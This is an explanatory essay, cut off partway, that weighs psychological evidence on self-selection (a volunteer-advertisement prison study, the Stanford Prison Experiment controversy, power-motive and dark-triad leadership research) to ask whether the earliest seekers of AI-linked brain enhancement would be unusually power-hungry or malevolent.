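# Would the first people to seek AI-linked brain enhancement be the least safe to empower? The evidence on self-selection

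## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Some BCIs rest on the scalp, while others need a surgeon to place electrodes in or on the brain. The people who live with such implants today are patients. In AI-linked neural augmentation, a healthy person would use a BCI to extend their own thinking with an AI system. This is still hypothetical, so nobody can yet observe what the first users are like. Some writers on AI risk fear that the first people to seek it would be unusually hungry for power, manipulative or careless of danger.

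The case for augmentation starts from a different fear, that people without enhancements may lose control of events if AI comes to outperform humans at most kinds of thinking. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, guessed in 2017 that humanity could either serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) A 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes him in support of "the merge" and argues that augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up with the changes AI will bring. Elon Musk has said that his implant company, Neuralink, exists to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

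A subtler argument for augmentation also explains why the character of the merged person matters so much. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists augmentation among the ways to give a very powerful mind acceptable goals. Writing human values into computer code from scratch is extremely hard, and augmentation avoids this by starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and raising its abilities. But whoever augments a person also takes on that person's existing values, including any cruelty. Bostrom adds that even good motives might not survive a great increase in intelligence.

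### The argument in steps

The worry about early users runs as follows.

1. Early augmentation will be risky, and it will promise a large advantage over people who go without.
2. People who want power, or who tolerate risk easily, will find that trade more attractive than other people do.
3. They will therefore make up a larger share of the first users than of the population.
4. The first users will gain a lead that is hard to reverse.
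5. So power will go to people who are more likely than average to misuse it.

The middle step of this argument is a question for psychology. Researchers can measure how much, if at all, people who volunteer for something dangerous, prestigious or performance-enhancing differ from people who don't. They cannot do this for augmentation until somebody offers it, so any estimate has to come from other settings, and its reliability depends on how closely those settings resemble augmentation.

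Whether the opening premise holds depends on the device. Hyperdimensional expects much of the merge to come through non-invasive products, such as earphones that detect the brain's electrical activity. Earphones carry no surgical risk, so tolerance of danger would hardly affect who adopts them first, and only the promised advantage would still separate early adopters from everyone else. The argument is strongest for an early implant that requires surgery and that nobody has had for long.

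Personality questionnaires provide no evidence about whether a lead would last, because that depends on technology and economics. The conclusion also assumes that the traits that draw people towards augmentation make them more likely to abuse what they gain from it, which the other steps do not establish.

### Where the worry comes from

The early versions concern uploads rather than implants. An upload is a mind that runs on a computer and is copied from a biological brain, using a hypothetical technique called whole brain emulation. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom imagined an upload that repeatedly makes itself more intelligent, each time using its greater intelligence to find further improvements, until it is far ahead of everyone else. It might then prevent other people from uploading, and the future would reflect the preferences of a single "egoistical" upload. The irreversible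 lead in the argument above comes from this scenario. Bostrom gave no reason, though, why the first upload would be egoistical rather than kind.

His 2014 book discusses character more explicitly. When Bostrom asks whether brain emulation would be safer than ordinary AI, he grants that an emulation might inherit human motives but questions how much safer that would make it, since people can be selfish and cruel. He hopes that those in charge would choose people of exceptional virtue to copy, but he worries that nobody can easily predict how even a well-chosen person would behave with superhuman intelligence and a chance to dominate the world.

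In a 2015 review of proposed responses to the risks of advanced AI, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy saw a similar difficulty with one of the more hopeful proposals, uploading a team of researchers. The team could run much faster than real time, giving them extra years to work on AI safety. But they might also wield tremendous power, so they would have to be extremely reliable.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) ask, "which human brains will be uploaded?" Their essay is about malevolent people, meaning those who are highly manipulative, self-important, and callous or sadistic. Such people, they argue, often crave power, may be better than others at getting it, and take more risks once they have it. A malevolent person among the first uploads could be disastrous for the long-term future, so they want candidates to be screened, especially the first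 ones.

In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) turned this into a prediction about volunteers, which they tested with a survey of attitudes to uploading. They proposed that the technology might appeal chiefly to callous and selfish people, who would abuse it for their own gain. They trace the idea to Bostrom's book and to Sotala and Yampolskiy, among others, but this slightly overstates what those two works say. In their passages on the motives of uploads, both works warn that an uploaded person might prove untrustworthy, but neither predicts that untrustworthy people would be the keenest to go first. That prediction is the part of the claim that evidence on volunteers can support or weaken.

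It is uncertain how much of the reasoning about uploads applies to implants. An upload can run faster on better hardware and add computing power over time, whereas a person with an implant still relies on a living brain. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives another reason uploads might hold on to power: digital people would not age or die, so their values could stay in force for a very long time, at worst through a stable totalitarian regime. Implant users would still grow old like everyone else.

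After collecting arguments on both sides in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav doubted that implants would help much against AI. niplav, who disclaims expertise in neuroscience, found no published account of how "merging" would work. Most proposals seemed to amount to faster communication between a person and a machine. If an implant makes a human supervisor twice as fast, an AI system that becomes twice as capable cancels the gain.

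That objection concerns competition between people and AI, but the worry about first users concerns competition among people. A doubling of speed that helps little against a machine could be a large advantage over a business rival or a political opponent. A better reason to doubt that the lead would last is that augmentation might spread quickly. Hyperdimensional borrows an idea from Alexis de Tocqueville's writing on American democracy, that when every career is open to everyone, each person's hopes grow but their strength shrinks, because everyone else has the same chances. If augmentation spread within a year or two of its arrival, the character of the first few hundred users would matter much less than if they had it to themselves for a decade.

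### Coming forward and getting in

Two processes decide who ends up in a group. In self-selection, people choose whether to come forward. In selection by others, gatekeepers such as trial doctors, employers or voters decide which candidates get in. The worry about early augmentation concerns self-selection, but the people who receive a device will have passed through both processes.

An invented example shows how far screening can undo or worsen the effect of self-selection. Suppose that 10 per cent of the population has some worrying trait, and that the trait makes people keener to volunteer, so that 200 of the first 1,000 volunteers have it. If doctors turn away half of those 200 and nobody else, 100 of the 900 recipients have the trait, or 11 per cent, which is almost the same as in the population. Suppose instead that the doctors like the trait, perhaps because they mistake it for drive.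 If they admit all 200 and only half of the other 800 volunteers, the share rises to a third.

Althaus and Baumann make the same point about political leaders. If a country chose its leaders by lottery, they would be as malevolent as the general public. Fierce competition for office may produce worse leaders than a lottery if it rewards ruthlessness, while a good selection procedure could produce better ones. Althaus and Baumann also suggest that gatekeepers sometimes knowingly choose malevolent people because narcissism and psychopathy can help a person negotiate, motivate staff or win over the public. A company or party may therefore benefit from a leader who makes the rest of the world worse off.

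Proposals for augmentation differ widely in how much gatekeeping they allow. Althaus and Baumann want the first candidates to face tests that they cannot cheat. Hyperdimensional treats merging as each individual's own decision and calls for minimal state interference beyond basic product and public safety. Under that arrangement, who gets enhanced would depend almost entirely on who volunteers. Genetic enhancement, which Althaus and Baumann also discuss, is outside the question of self-selection because embryos do not choose to be enhanced.

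There is not yet a test for these traits that nobody can cheat. Psychologists mostly measure them with interviews or self-report questionnaires, and Althaus and Baumann point out that a clever and malevolent candidate can lie. Someone who badly wants an implant has much more to gain from lying than an anonymous study participant does, so a difference that shows up clearly in research could still be very hard to detect when a clinic screens candidates.

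### Wanting power and misusing it

The power motive is a lasting desire to have impact on, control or influence over other people. Despots have it, but head teachers and charity founders may have it too. Althaus and Baumann worry about bad leaders more than most, but they list several leaders who held great power in rather autocratic systems and used it comparatively well, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew. They also concede that hindsight may distort the record, because historians look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broad dangers such as war and extremism fairly weak. Evidence that volunteers want power more than other people do would therefore support the third step of the argument but leave the fifth open.

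The dark triad, a group of three overlapping traits that psychologists measure in ordinary people, is more closely related to misuse. Althaus and Baumann add a fourth trait, sadism, which is pleasure in other people's suffering. Two further traits concern risk and novelty and do not in themselves involve ill will.

| Trait | Meaning | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Power motive | Lasting desire to have impact on, control or influence over other people | "I want to be the one whose decision settles the matter." |
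| Machiavellianism (dark triad) | Calculating, manipulative and self-interested way of dealing with others | "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way." |
| Narcissism (dark triad) | Inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration | "People see me as a natural leader." |
| Psychopathy (dark triad) | Callousness, impulsiveness and lack of guilt | "Payback needs to be quick and nasty." |
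| Sensation seeking | Desire for new and intense experience, and readiness to take risks for it | "I would try a dangerous sport just to know how it feels." |
| Novelty seeking | Mixture of curiosity, impulsiveness and dislike of rules | "I drop a plan as soon as something more interesting turns up." |

The three dark triad statements come from the Short Dark Triad, a 27-statement questionnaire that Laakasuo and colleagues used in their survey. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements for the other three traits are illustrations and don't come from a published scale.

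These traits are matters of degree. Plenty of decent people would agree that others see them as a natural leader, and most people who score above average on psychopathy are neither criminals nor patients. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for the rare people with very high scores.

Recklessness and malice are different traits, but they are easily confused, partly because psychopathy questionnaires tend to ask about both. Althaus and Baumann report that psychopathy in particular is associated with extreme risk-taking. They also think that a callous person with good self-control is probably more dangerous than a callous and impulsive one, who tends to get caught. A mountaineer who scores high on sensation seeking mainly endangers himself. If the first implant volunteers were only thrill-seekers, the main concern would be that they might carelessly ignore warning signs in a technology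 whose failures could also hurt others.

Power may also change people who never sought it. niplav raises the possibility that a small group with greatly enhanced intelligence would become "drunk with power", whatever its members were like beforehand. Studies of who volunteers for things don't address this danger, because they describe the people who come forward, not the device's effect on them.

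### Two ways to measure a difference

Studies of volunteers report their results mainly as one of two numbers, and a basketball club can illustrate both. Suppose the adults of a town average 170 cm in height, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The standard deviation measures how widely people spread around the average. For traits like height, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, here between 160 and 180 cm.

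The standardised difference, d, is the difference between the averages of two groups, measured in standard deviations. If the members of the club average 175 cm, the other adults average 170 cm and the standard deviation is 10 cm, then d = (175 − 170) / 10 = 0.5. Psychologists commonly call 0.2 a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Even with a medium difference, the groups overlap a lot. The average member is taller than about 69 per cent of the other adults, but the club still has many short players, and most of the town's tall people may not belong to it.

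The correlation, r, describes how closely two measures move together across a set of people. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Suppose every adult in the town rates how much they would like to play basketball, and the correlation between height and keenness is 0.2. People who are one standard deviation taller than average will then be, on average, 0.2 standard deviations keener than average. The square of r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. Here that is 0.04, so 96 per cent of the variation in keenness has no linear relation to height.

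An opinion survey usually yields an r, because everyone in it answers both sets of questions, including people who would never act on their answers. Comparing people who joined with people who stayed away yields a d, which is closer to the evidence needed to test the argument about first users. Neither number shows why the relationship exists. The club's players may be tall because tall people enjoy the game more, or because the coach recruits tall people.

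## Who answers an advertisement for a prison study

In most real groups, as in the basketball club, self-selection and selection by others are hard to tell apart. In 2004 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland, psychologists at Western Kentucky University, studied self-selection more or less on its own by looking at who applies. They suspected that recruitment for a famous experiment on cruelty had unintentionally drawn unusually harsh people.

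In the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo's team advertised for male students to join "a psychological study of prison life" at $15 a day. Seventy-five men answered. The researchers chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a university basement. They had planned to run the experiment for up to two weeks but stopped after six days, because some guards had become cruel and several prisoners had broken down. Zimbardo concluded that a powerful situation can lead good people to do evil. Random assignment makes it likely that the guards and prisoners were similar at the start, but they had all answered the same advertisement, so both groups may have differed from other young men.

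### Two advertisements

In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, Carnahan and McFarland describe a test they later published as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007). They placed two advertisements in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee. One recruited male students for "a psychological study of prison life", at $70 a day (equivalent to about $15 in 1971) for one to two weeks. The other was identical except that it omitted the words "of prison life" and gave different e-mail addresses. Each version ran at three universities. The researchers matched the two sets of universities on total student numbers and randomly chose which set got which advertisement.

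If the researchers had compared prison-study volunteers only with students in general, they could not have interpreted a difference, because people who answer any advertisement of this kind may be short of money, free in May or curious about psychology. Those reasons apply equally to both advertisements, so if the two groups of applicants differ in personality, the most likely cause is the three extra words. Life as a guard could not have changed anyone, since no simulation took place. Applicants returned a questionnaire by e-mail, and the researchers later told them the study's real purpose.

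Carnahan and McFarland also tried to copy the Stanford screening. They excluded 48 applicants who reported mental health problems or a criminal record, in themselves or their close family, or more than one act of theft, vandalism or fighting since the age of 13. That left 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the plain one. Any difference between these groups therefore remained after screening, although the screening relied on what applicants reported.

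The researchers measured seven traits, including right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation. Right-wing authoritarianism combines submission to authority with a readiness to harm people when authorities approve of it. Social dominance orientation is support for a hierarchy in which some groups dominate others. The averages below are per question, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Questionnaire | Prison study (30 men) | Plain study (61 men) | d |
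|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness | Aggression Questionnaire, 6 items | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| Social dominance | Social Dominance Orientation Scale, 16 items | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| Narcissism | Narcissistic Personality Inventory, 14 items | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| Machiavellianism | Mach-IV, 20 items | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.56 |
| Authoritarianism | Right-Wing Authoritarianism Scale, 12 items | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
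| Empathy | Interpersonal Reactivity Index, 14 items | 3.4 | 3.6 | −0.44 |
| Altruism | Self-Report Altruism Scale, 14 items | 2.4 | 2.6 | −0.43 |

Carnahan and McFarland report t-values (the gap between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that gap) rather than standardised differences (d). The approximate d values in the table are the t-values multiplied by √(1/30 + 1/61), or 0.223. For Machiavellianism, d is 2.49 × 0.223 = 0.56.

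All seven differences are in the direction that Carnahan and McFarland predicted, and most are of medium size. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prison volunteer was more Machiavellian than about 71 per cent of the other group. But the samples are small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.0 standard deviations, so it could be trivial or very large. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. With the more usual two-tailed tests, the differences in authoritarianism, empathy and altruism would not be statistically significant, but the other four, including those in the two dark triad traits, would be.

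The prison volunteers' average score for Machiavellianism was almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so they were not extreme as a group. But their scores for aggressiveness and social dominance varied more than those of the other volunteers, so the group may have included a few men with very high scores. That matters for the argument about augmentation because Althaus and Baumann worry mainly about people at the extreme.

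Carnahan and McFarland also tested how well the seven scores together predicted which advertisement a man had answered. Their statistical model was right for 80 per cent of the applicants, while guessing "plain study" every time would have been right for 67 per cent. The model correctly identified 57 of the 61 plain-study volunteers but only 16 of the 30 prison-study volunteers, so it mistook nearly half of the prison-study volunteers for men who had answered the plain advertisement. A model using only aggressiveness, narcissism and social dominance was just as accurate. Adding the manipulativeness score to those three did not significantly improve the prediction.

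### Drawn in or put off

The plain advertisement drew its 61 eligible applicants in two weeks, but the prison advertisement drew so few that the researchers eventually ran it at two of the universities that had already carried the plain one. Those two universities supplied 12 of the 30 prison volunteers. The three where the prison advertisement first ran supplied only 18, although students there had more time to respond. The 12 did not differ significantly from the 18 on any trait, but with groups that small, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

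These numbers suggest that the words "of prison life" put off a large share of the men who would otherwise have applied. The skew could have arisen simply because gentler students were more likely to stay away. Carnahan and McFarland mostly write of volunteers being drawn to the study, but their design cannot separate the two explanations. For augmentation, deterrence may matter more than attraction. An early implant would frighten many people, and if caution or concern for others kept them away, the remaining volunteers could be unusual even if the device had no special appeal to ruthless people.

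The applicants might also have tailored their answers, perhaps exaggerating their toughness to seem suited to a prison. To test this, Carnahan and McFarland asked 80 other students to fill in the questionnaire as if applying for the prison study, and 69 as if applying for the plain one. The two groups did not differ on any of the seven traits. The test is not decisive, because most of these students were women and none stood to earn $70 a day. But some of the original differences are hard to explain as attempts to impress. For example, the prison volunteers reported that they less often helped classmates they did not know with homework.

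### A harsh setting or a wish for power

The advertisement did not mention guards or prisoners, and Carnahan and McFarland think most applicants probably expected to be prisoners. This makes the result harder to use as evidence about power, because the advertisement offered little to attract a man who mainly wanted control over other people, and he would have had a fair chance of spending two weeks as a prisoner.

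The researchers attribute this to the similar public images of prisoners and guards. They asked 42 male students to rate how most people see prisoners, guards and average men on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings for "aggressive" were 6.1 for prisoners, 5.6 for guards and 3.7 for average men. Both roles also scored higher than average men for being manipulative and dominating, and lower for being empathetic. A man with these qualities might therefore feel he would fit in as either a prisoner or a guard.

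Narcissism fits this explanation less well. The students did not rate prisoners or guards as significantly more self-centred than average men, yet narcissism was one of the larger differences between the two groups of volunteers. Perhaps narcissistic men liked the idea of an unusual and intense experience, or expected to do well in it, but the study provides no way to tell.

None of the seven questionnaires measures the power motive. Social dominance comes closest, but a person can believe in hierarchy without expecting to be at the top, and authoritarianism includes a willingness to submit. Carnahan and McFarland therefore showed only that a harsh, hierarchical setting appeals more to some personalities than to others. A researcher could test for the power motive more directly by advertising separately for guards and for prisoners.

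This limits how far the result applies to augmentation. An implant that connected its user to an AI system would not have a prison's reputation for brutality, so it might not especially appeal to aggressive people. But it would openly offer an advantage, and people who wanted power would know what they were applying for. The prison study does not estimate how strongly they would respond.

### The dispute over Stanford

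Carnahan and McFarland concede that it is much less certain whether self-selection also shaped the original experiment. They recruited in 2004, whereas Zimbardo recruited in 1971, and his interviews might have screened out the kind of men their questionnaires picked up. They did find one hint of self-selection in the original data. The Stanford participants averaged about 4.57 on an older authoritarianism scale, compared with 3.78 for the 2,099 people on whom its developers had tested it and 4.73 for a sample of 110 San Quentin prison inmates. But the comparison figures were two decades old by the time of the experiment.

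Zimbardo and his colleague Craig Haney replied in 2009. According to *The Forgotten Role of Individual Differences in the Stanford Prison Experiment* (McGreal, 2013), they accused psychology of explaining bad behaviour by people's traits, no matter how much evidence pointed to the circumstances. They argued that their precautions had ruled out such an explanation at Stanford. The participants' personality scores had fallen within the normal range, had not differed between guards and prisoners, and had not predicted who behaved badly within either role. Haney and Zimbardo regarded the difference in authoritarianism as fairly small.

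McFarland and Carnahan (2009), in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, answered that the Stanford experiment, as a model of how situations work, neglects both self-selection and selection by others. They argued that character had already influenced who was in the mock prison, though they did not deny that the prison strongly affected the men inside it. According to McGreal, they added that eight of the ten traits measured at Stanford had never been linked to abusive behaviour, so normal scores on those eight were not evidence that the men were unlikely to be abusive.

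The critics have the stronger statistical argument. Haney and Zimbardo's second precaution does not rule out self-selection, because guards and prisoners who had all answered the same advertisement would resemble each other even if it had attracted an unusual group. The third relies on too small a sample. McGreal notes that the 11 guards fell into three types, which he calls good, tough but fair, and mean, with three or four men in each. He calculates that detecting a medium-sized effect of personality would take about 50 people of each type, and that a study of 21 people would have less than a 9 per cent chance of finding one. The failure to predict the guards' behaviour from their scores is therefore almost no evidence either way about whether personality mattered.

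Later work on the Stanford archive complicates both sides' accounts. *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, 2019) found that the experimenters had directly encouraged the guards to act tough. Before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo told the guards that they could create boredom, fear and a sense of powerlessness. In a recording quoted in Prison Legal News' *Landmark Stanford Prison Experiment Criticized Sham*, David Jaffe, the assistant who acted as warden, urges a reluctant guard to get more involved because every guard has to be "what we call a 'tough guard'". *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* (Perry, 2025) reports that the French historian Thibault Le Texier has documented the coaching in a book. In *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, Zimbardo denied that any of these criticisms changed the experiment's main conclusion.

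Two later mock prisons suggest that the coaching mattered. Haslam and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which guards received authoritarian, democratic or participatory instructions, and only the authoritarian ones led to behaviour like that at Stanford. In a study Reicher and Haslam published in 2006, the experimenters banned violence but gave the guards no other instructions, and the guards showed no inclination to be cruel. Reicher and Haslam have their own theory to defend, that people turn cruel when leaders persuade them that cruelty serves a worthy cause. Still, the Stanford guards' cruelty could have come from the role, the instructions, the men's characters or a mixture, and an experiment with no comparison group cannot separate them. The two-advertisement study avoids this problem because its results concern only who applied.

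### Like-minded volunteers together

Carnahan and McFarland suggest how modest differences between volunteers might still have serious results. Groups tend to intensify the inclinations their members share, which psychologists call group polarisation. In their published paper, quoted in *Can good people really turn bad?* (Jarrett, 2007), they propose that people of similar character may have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse". A man who is slightly more callous than average might hold back among kinder people, who would object, but not among others like himself.

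They did not test this directly, since they never put their volunteers in a prison. As support, they cite general research on group polarisation and a study in which burglars reported committing more burglaries when they worked in groups. Their most vivid example is the abuse of Iraqi detainees by American soldiers at Abu Ghraib prison. The guards' company commander testified that two ringleaders, Charles Graner and Ivan Frederick, had asked to work in the section known as the hard site because they had experience as prison guards. The commander, who had none, agreed. He later learned that Graner's previous employer had reportedly dismissed him for similar conduct. In this case, the men selected themselves and a poorly informed commander let them in. But investigators singled them out after a scandal, so we can't tell from their case how often this happens.

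If the idea is right, averages alone would understate the risk from a skewed group of early implant users who spent much of their time together, for instance at one company. The effect would matter less if they were scattered among people without implants.

### Would it happen again?

There appears to be no published direct replication of the two-advertisement study, which is a serious weakness for a result that rests on 30 prison volunteers. The nearest later test is *Recruitment Strategies Bias Sampling and Shape Replicability* (Vaughan-Johnston, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024), which reports three experiments with 1,009 North American students in total. In the first, 243 students rated the appeal of 16 invented studies, whose descriptions varied in whether they mentioned money, quick course credit, fun or an interesting research question. The appeal of these features differed between students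 who cared mainly about rewards and those who cared mainly about the experience. In the other two, the wording also changed what kind of student turned up. The experiments measured motivation, not aggression or narcissism, so they support the general mechanism but not the particular differences that Carnahan and McFarland found.

Older studies that Carnahan and McFarland review also found self-selection, though the volunteers were not always worse than average. Sympathetic people were more likely to volunteer for research on helping others in distress, and empathetic students were more likely to volunteer for community work that would bring them into contact with people in need. Who seeks augmentation first might therefore depend partly on how its makers describe it. A company that sold an implant as a way to outcompete rivals could attract different people from one that recruited volunteers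 for medical research, even if both offered the same device.

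## Who seeks leadership: the power motive and the dark triad

The prison advertisement offered applicants no power, so it could not show whether people who want power are quicker to seek it. Leadership does offer power, and psychologists have spent more than half a century studying who pursues it. But people who want to lead also need voters or employers to choose them.

This research covers three outcomes that are easy to confuse: wanting to lead, being chosen to lead, and leading well. Wanting to lead is the closest to volunteering for an implant. Being chosen, which psychologists call leadership emergence, also depends on other people's judgement. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* explains that emergence means becoming influential in a group, while effectiveness means performing well in the role. A trait could easily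 help with one of these outcomes and do nothing for the others.

### Scoring stories for the power motive

People who crave power may hide it, and some may not realise it, so the Harvard psychologist David McClelland and his colleague David Winter measured the desire for power indirectly. They showed people a few ambiguous pictures, such as a ship's captain talking to a man in a suit, and asked them to write a short story about each. A scorer counted the passages in which a character tried to have an effect on somebody else. McClelland and Winter reasoned that people who care about power would put more of it into their stories.

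Winter based his scoring rules on an experiment described in *The Power Motive* (1973). He showed one group of business students a film of John F. Kennedy's inauguration and another group an unrelated film. Both groups then wrote stories, and Winter built his manual from the kinds of imagery that were more common after the Kennedy film. Scorers using a later version count forceful action, control, persuasion, unrequested help, attempts to impress, and anything that provokes strong emotion in another person. For example, "the captain orders him off the bridge" and "the captain insists on lending him a coat" would both score, but "they talk about the weather" would not.

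The same rules work on any prose, so Winter could also score speeches by politicians who would never have agreed to a psychological test. He divided the number of power images by the word count so that longer speeches wouldn't automatically score higher. One objection is that presidents employ speechwriters. Winter replied that presidents choose their writers and approve the text, but a speech still reflects the occasion and the audience more than a private story does.

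Trained scorers agree with one another well. Before they work on research data, they normally have to reach at least 85 per cent agreement with an expert on practice stories. People's scores are less consistent over time. In 1977, Winter and Abigail Stewart asked people to write stories twice, a week apart. The two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.3 when the researchers asked for different stories the second time, but at about 0.6 when they told people not to worry about repeating themselves. A correlation of 0.6 is high enough for comparing large groups, but too low for a clinic to decide whether an applicant is dangerously keen on power.

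These scores also have little relation to what people report about themselves on questionnaires. McClelland thought that stories reveal an implicit motive that guides behaviour over many years, while questionnaires capture the goals that people consciously hold and act on when they make a deliberate choice. Sceptics can reply that one of the methods may not measure a desire for power at all. If McClelland was right, a questionnaire might be the better guide to who signs up for an implant, since signing up is a deliberate choice. The surveys on enhancement measure power as a consciously held value.

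Economists instead measure the desire for power by charging for it. *Allure of Power* (2025) describes a "Monetary Power Game" in which paired players can spend money to gain power over their partners. The experiment separates several possible attractions of power, including control over who gets what and recognition for making the decision. It also measures how often people buy power they don't use and tests whether personal characteristics predict how much they spend. Spending real money is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, and it resembles the choice an early implant user would face, because an implant would also have a price.

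### What the motive predicts

Winter found that students who scored high on the power motive were more likely to hold office in student organisations. They also tended to enter jobs that involve directing or influencing other people, such as business management, teaching, psychology, journalism and the clergy. This is some of the best evidence that people with a strong power motive sort themselves into positions of influence. But someone who wanted absolute power would be unlikely to choose most of these jobs.

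The results for American presidents were more mixed. In *Leader Appeal, Leader Performance, and the Motive Profiles of Leaders and Followers* (1987), Winter scored their first inaugural addresses. Presidents who used more power imagery were more likely to take the country into a war, and historians tended to rate them as greater. The two findings may not be fully independent, since historians often admire wartime leaders. There have also been too few presidents for a precise estimate, and a president does not decide alone whether there will be a war.

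Power imagery therefore seems to predict that a leader will do something consequential, but not whether it will be good or bad. McClelland and Winter spent years trying to work out what determines that.

### Restraint and responsibility

McClelland distinguished two forms of the power motive. People with a socialised power motive want influence to benefit a group or cause, while those with a personalised one want to dominate others for their own satisfaction. In *Power Is the Great Motivator* (1976), he and David Burnham argued that good managers care more about having influence than being liked, but use that influence on behalf of the organisation.

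His main measure of the difference was restraint, which he estimated by counting how often the word "not" appeared in a person's stories. He reasoned that people who restrain their own impulses also write about characters who hold back. Among men with a strong power motive, those with low restraint were more likely to drink heavily and behave aggressively, while those with high restraint were more likely to hold office in organisations.

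In *Leadership Motive Pattern and Long-Term Success in Management* (1982), McClelland and Richard Boyatzis tested this on the careers of managers at the American telephone company AT&T, using stories the managers had written when they joined. Those who had risen furthest after 8 and 16 years tended to combine a moderate or strong power motive, a weak desire for friendly relations, and high restraint. The pattern did not predict success among managers with engineering responsibilities, whose promotion may have depended more on technical skill.

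The stories came years before the promotions, so success could not have produced the motive. But promotion doesn't clearly show whether a person's power motive is socialised, because a restrained person may hold back out of concern for others or may just be good at waiting. Althaus and Baumann worry about callous people with good self-control, who would probably also score high on restraint and get promoted.

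Winter's measure of responsibility, which he and Nicole Barenbaum introduced in *Responsibility and the Power Motive in Women and Men* (1985), comes closer to the moral question. Scorers look for characters who respect moral or legal standards, feel obligations, care about other people, worry about consequences or judge their own conduct. A stronger power motive went with holding office and other socially acceptable ways of having influence among people with high responsibility scores, but with drinking, fighting and sexual exploitation among those with low scores. In *A Motivational Model of Leadership* (1991), Winter returned to the AT&T managers and found that a strong power motive combined with high responsibility also predicted promotion.

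These findings support the claim that people who want power seek positions that provide it. They weaken the assumption that such people will then abuse it, since the motive had nearly opposite effects depending on a person's sense of responsibility. If early implants attracted people with a strong power motive, the danger would depend largely on whether those people also had little sense of responsibility. Measuring dark triad traits is a more direct way to look for such people.

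### Narcissism and being chosen to lead

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, giving more weight to the larger ones. Researchers in this field usually also adjust the pooled correlation upwards, because unreliable questionnaires and ratings make a relationship look weaker than it is.

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined 18 samples with a total of 3,131 people and found a correlation between narcissism and leadership emergence of 0.12 before adjustment and 0.16 after it. The relationship is real but weak. Even using the adjusted figure, a linear relation with narcissism accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in who emerges as a leader.

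The prison study reported gaps between groups, so comparing it with a correlation requires a rough conversion. Suppose the most leader-like tenth of a group take charge and scores follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.12 then implies that these leaders average about 0.23 standard deviations more narcissistic than everyone else. The gap in narcissism between Carnahan and McFarland's two groups of volunteers was 0.70 standard deviations. The 0.70 estimate is very imprecise, but the comparison gives no reason to expect leadership to attract narcissists more strongly than a mock prison did.

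Most of the 18 samples consisted of undergraduates, often in a leaderless group discussion, where a few strangers receive a problem to solve with nobody in charge. Afterwards, they or trained observers rate who acted as the leader. The exercise does not separate wanting to lead from being chosen, because a narcissist who badly wants to be in charge will probably speak first and often, and the others may then rate that person as a leader. The correlation was 0.17 among undergraduates and 0.12 among working adults.

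Extraversion, the tendency to be outgoing, energetic and assertive, accounts for the whole relationship. Grijalva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between narcissism and extraversion, and an earlier meta-analysis had found one of 0.33 between extraversion and leadership emergence. If narcissists stood out only because they are extraverted, the correlation between narcissism and emergence should be 0.55 × 0.33, or 0.18. The actual figure was 0.16, which is slightly lower. The standard formula for the effect of narcissism among equally extraverted people gives

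(0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.55²) = −0.03,

which is close to zero. In other words, a quiet narcissist has no advantage over a quiet person who is not narcissistic.

The link between narcissism and leadership is still not harmless, because a group that chooses extraverted leaders will end up with more narcissists at the top. The explanation for the link matters more for predicting whether the same thing would happen with implants. Talking confidently in front of strangers helps a person become a leader, but it should help much less with getting a medical device, unless doctors also prefer candidates who make a good impression.

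The good impression narcissists make tends to fade. The correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week, and 0.09 when they had known them for longer. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits an earlier study that Grijalva and colleagues describe, in which students met for group discussions over several weeks. The students at first described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining, but by the end they called them hostile, arrogant and cold. Doctors who met an implant candidate several times over a few months might therefore judge that person's character better than doctors who relied on one interview.

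### Psychopathy and Machiavellianism

Landay, Harms and Crede (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled 92 samples and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and leadership emergence. They concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders may be overblown. Popular articles often claim that business leaders are disproportionately psychopaths, and one headline quoted by Iowa State University (2018) put the figure at one chief executive in five. Credé told the university that people with these tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but that nothing suggested "every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths".

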